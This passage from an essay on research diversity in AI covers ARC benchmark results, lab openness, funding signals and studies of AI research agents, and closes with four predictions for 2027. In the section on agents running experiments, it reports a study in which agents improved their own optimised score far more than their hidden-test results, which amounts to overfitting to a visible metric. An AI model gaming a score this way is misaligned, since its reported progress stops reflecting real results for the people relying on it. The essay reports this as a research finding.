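Other small networks still struggle with the harder puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another recursive network that scores 59.5% on the first version of ARC but only 11.67% on the second. These networks seem to be much better at applying one unfamiliar rule than at combining several, as the second version usually requires.

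Differences in training can make such comparisons unreliable. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* cites a score of 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for a competing network, URM, and notes that URM has twice as many blocks and trained for twice as long. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, URM and the other comparison networks all scored 5.83% or lower with one attempt per puzzle.

An indicator based on results should also require some breadth. A network trained only on ARC's coloured grids can't hold a conversation or control a robot, whatever its score. It would mean much more if one system without an LLM did well at ARC, a robot task and a subject such as mathematics. The source of its training data also matters, because a model "trained from scratch" on puzzles that an LLM wrote still depends on LLMs.

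### Published methods

In late 2026 the leading American labs were still withholding most of what an outsider would need to rebuild their models. Among the new labs, AMI Labs has publicly committed to publishing papers and releasing code, so the secrecy that ClawBeat reported may be temporary. Safe Superintelligence has not described its method at all. If more new labs follow its example, the field could pursue more approaches while each researcher knows about fewer of them.

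Contest papers show what fuller disclosure looks like. Frieder describes his methods in enough detail that another team could start from them. He explains how he fitted a 176-billion-parameter model onto small chips by removing some of its specialised sub-networks and storing the others with only three bits per parameter, and how he trained a second, faster model to draft text for the large one to check.

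More openness doesn't automatically produce more variety. After DeepSeek published its method for R1, many developers trained reasoning models in much the same way. Publishing a successful method encourages copying, but reporting a failure can lead researchers to try something else. The most informative measure would therefore be the number of negative results published by frontier labs, which had published very few.

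### When the indicators disagree

A few large investments can make funding look diverse while research stays narrow. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied had only 40 papers with "world model" as a keyword in 2025. AMI then raised about $1 billion. If AMI hires 200 people and publishes rarely, world models will be far better funded without any visible change in published research.

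Conversely, papers could be varied while nearly all the money went to LLMs, if hundreds of university groups explored different ideas on a few chips each. Under Kitcher's assumptions, this could be worse than a single large bet, because an approach that needs a critical mass of people makes no progress if its supporters are scattered.

The indicators should also move at different times. Investors can change their minds in a week, while researchers need months to change jobs and perhaps two years to produce papers. The pattern in late 2026, with more money for rivals but few other changes, is consistent with either the start of a real shift or investors simply backing a few famous people. Only the later indicators can show which explanation is right.

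### Will AI agents widen the search?

AI agents that write code and run experiments could change research diversity by making ideas easier to test. That should help people with an unfashionable idea and no staff, such as the two who built AlexNet. But if researchers also let agents choose the ideas, and the agents tend to select similar ones, the field could test fewer ideas even while running many more experiments.

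The largest direct test suggests that AI-generated research ideas are less varied than human ones. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 12 scientific fields, using five LLMs and five ways of organising them. Each run started with five related papers. They then turned every idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers.

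The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human work did, although the prompts asked for novelty and one set asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Ideas from different LLMs were still closer together than human papers were, so using several models didn't solve the problem. Mathematics was the only field where the AI ideas were not more concentrated.

The 7.5% gap is modest, and part of it could come from LLMs describing different ideas in similar language. Four of the five models were also fairly small, but the fifth and strongest, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, about 11% below the matching human papers. These results don't suggest that better models will close the gap by themselves.

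#### What happens when agents run the experiments

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly change the code for training or prompting a small language model and keep each change that improves a score. Over 500 rounds, the agents went on editing different lines of code, so their work looked varied, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50–70%. The agents kept returning to a few reliable tricks, such as adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step.

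This narrowing went along with worse research. By round 300, the agents' own score had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as their results on separate tests that they couldn't see.

He and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the system picks the next experiment. The agent proposes several changes, and the system gives each a weight of

*w* = *p*^(−1/*τ*)

where *p* is the share of recent successful changes of the same kind and *τ* sets how strongly to favour rare ones. Suppose *τ* is 1. If half of the recent changes adjusted the learning rate, another such change gets a weight of 2. If a twentieth of them altered what the model is trying to minimise, a change of that kind gets a weight of 20, so the system is ten times as likely to try it. The system also rejects near-duplicates and goes back to an earlier version when the hidden tests stop improving. Together these measures cut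 the loss of variety by 69.1%, with little or no cost in speed.

Developers can also ask agents to be less conventional. In *Station*, a shared environment for AI researchers, agents must name up to three technical assumptions that everyone relies on without question, then consider how to challenge them (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the prompt). Human researchers could benefit from the same exercise. But Tang and Yang's agents were also told to be original, and they stayed close to their starting papers. Changing which proposals get tested looks more promising than asking agents for better ones.

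Someone also has to look at all the proposals together, because reviewers who score one idea at a time would not notice that many are alike. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each be new compared with the existing literature and still follow a handful of templates.

#### Evidence on the other side

Two studies found that agents explored quite widely. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, let Claude and Gemini agents run 10,469 experiments over 27 days to find the best system for recognising collisions in dashcam videos. The agents settled on a combination that no person had proposed, pairing V-JEPA 2, the video model from LeCun's group at Meta, with a network called Zipformer. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for choosing at random.

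The LLM agents chose V-JEPA 2, a component from a rival approach, and all of the best 100 experiments used it. But the agents were choosing from 120 basic designs, made up of six video or image models, five ways of processing a sequence and four ways of combining the results. Li emphasises that the choice of design explains 94% of the variation in scores. That shows that the design mattered, but not that the agents searched broadly.

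The other study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), asked agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same question and data that researchers had previously given to 73 human teams. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, while Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex. Both agents reached estimates broadly similar to those of the human teams.

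But these agents worked on a fixed question, and the complaint about AI research mainly concerns which questions people ask. A team of agents could try fifty ways to train an LLM without considering whether to train something else.

#### AI in other sciences

Evidence from science as a whole shows that AI can have either effect. In a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, described by the UChicago Data Science Institute, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively. The data mostly predates modern AI agents, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. The range of topics could still shrink because AI works best where data is already plentiful.

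AlphaFold had nearly the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. AlphaFold supplied the missing structures, which made less popular proteins easier to study. They found no such shift yet in early drug development.

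The difference may depend on whether people let AI choose what to study. AlphaFold made neglected options easier to pursue and left scientists to choose among them, while Tang and Yang's agents made cautious choices themselves. If researchers use agents mainly for cheap engineering work, the alternatives to LLMs should benefit most, because they have the fewest people and the least ready-made software. If labs ask agents what to work on next, the agents will draw on a literature that LLMs already dominate.

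### Four predictions for the end of 2027

Critics of the LLM path should be willing to bet on the first two of these, and its defenders on the other two. All four have a deadline of 31 December 2027.

1. **A system with no pretrained LLM will score at least 70% on ARC-AGI-2.** ARC Prize would have to verify the score, and the system's training data could not include puzzles written by an LLM. This would roughly double the 2026 result and show that general knowledge from human text is not necessary for this kind of reasoning. The chance is perhaps one in three.

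2. **AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence will beat every LLM-based entrant in an independent test.** Its own system must contain no pretrained LLM, somebody else must run the test, and at least one current frontier model must take part. A robot task would count. This is less likely than the first prediction, mainly because both labs are so new, but success would do more for their approaches than another billion dollars.

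3. **The highest verified score on ARC-AGI-4 will belong to a system built on a pretrained LLM.** ARC Prize intends the test to require new ideas, so it should be a hard place for a model of existing text to win. It is still close to a safe bet. If the prediction fails, the case that LLMs are the shortest route to AGI will have taken a serious blow.

4. **At least 1% of papers at Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences in 2027 will have "world model" as a keyword.** The share was 0.2% in 2025, after the number of papers had quadrupled in a year. Defenders who say that researchers can move freely to a promising idea should expect this growth to continue now that the money has arrived. If the share is still below 1%, Chollet's supporters will have better evidence that the field is stuck.
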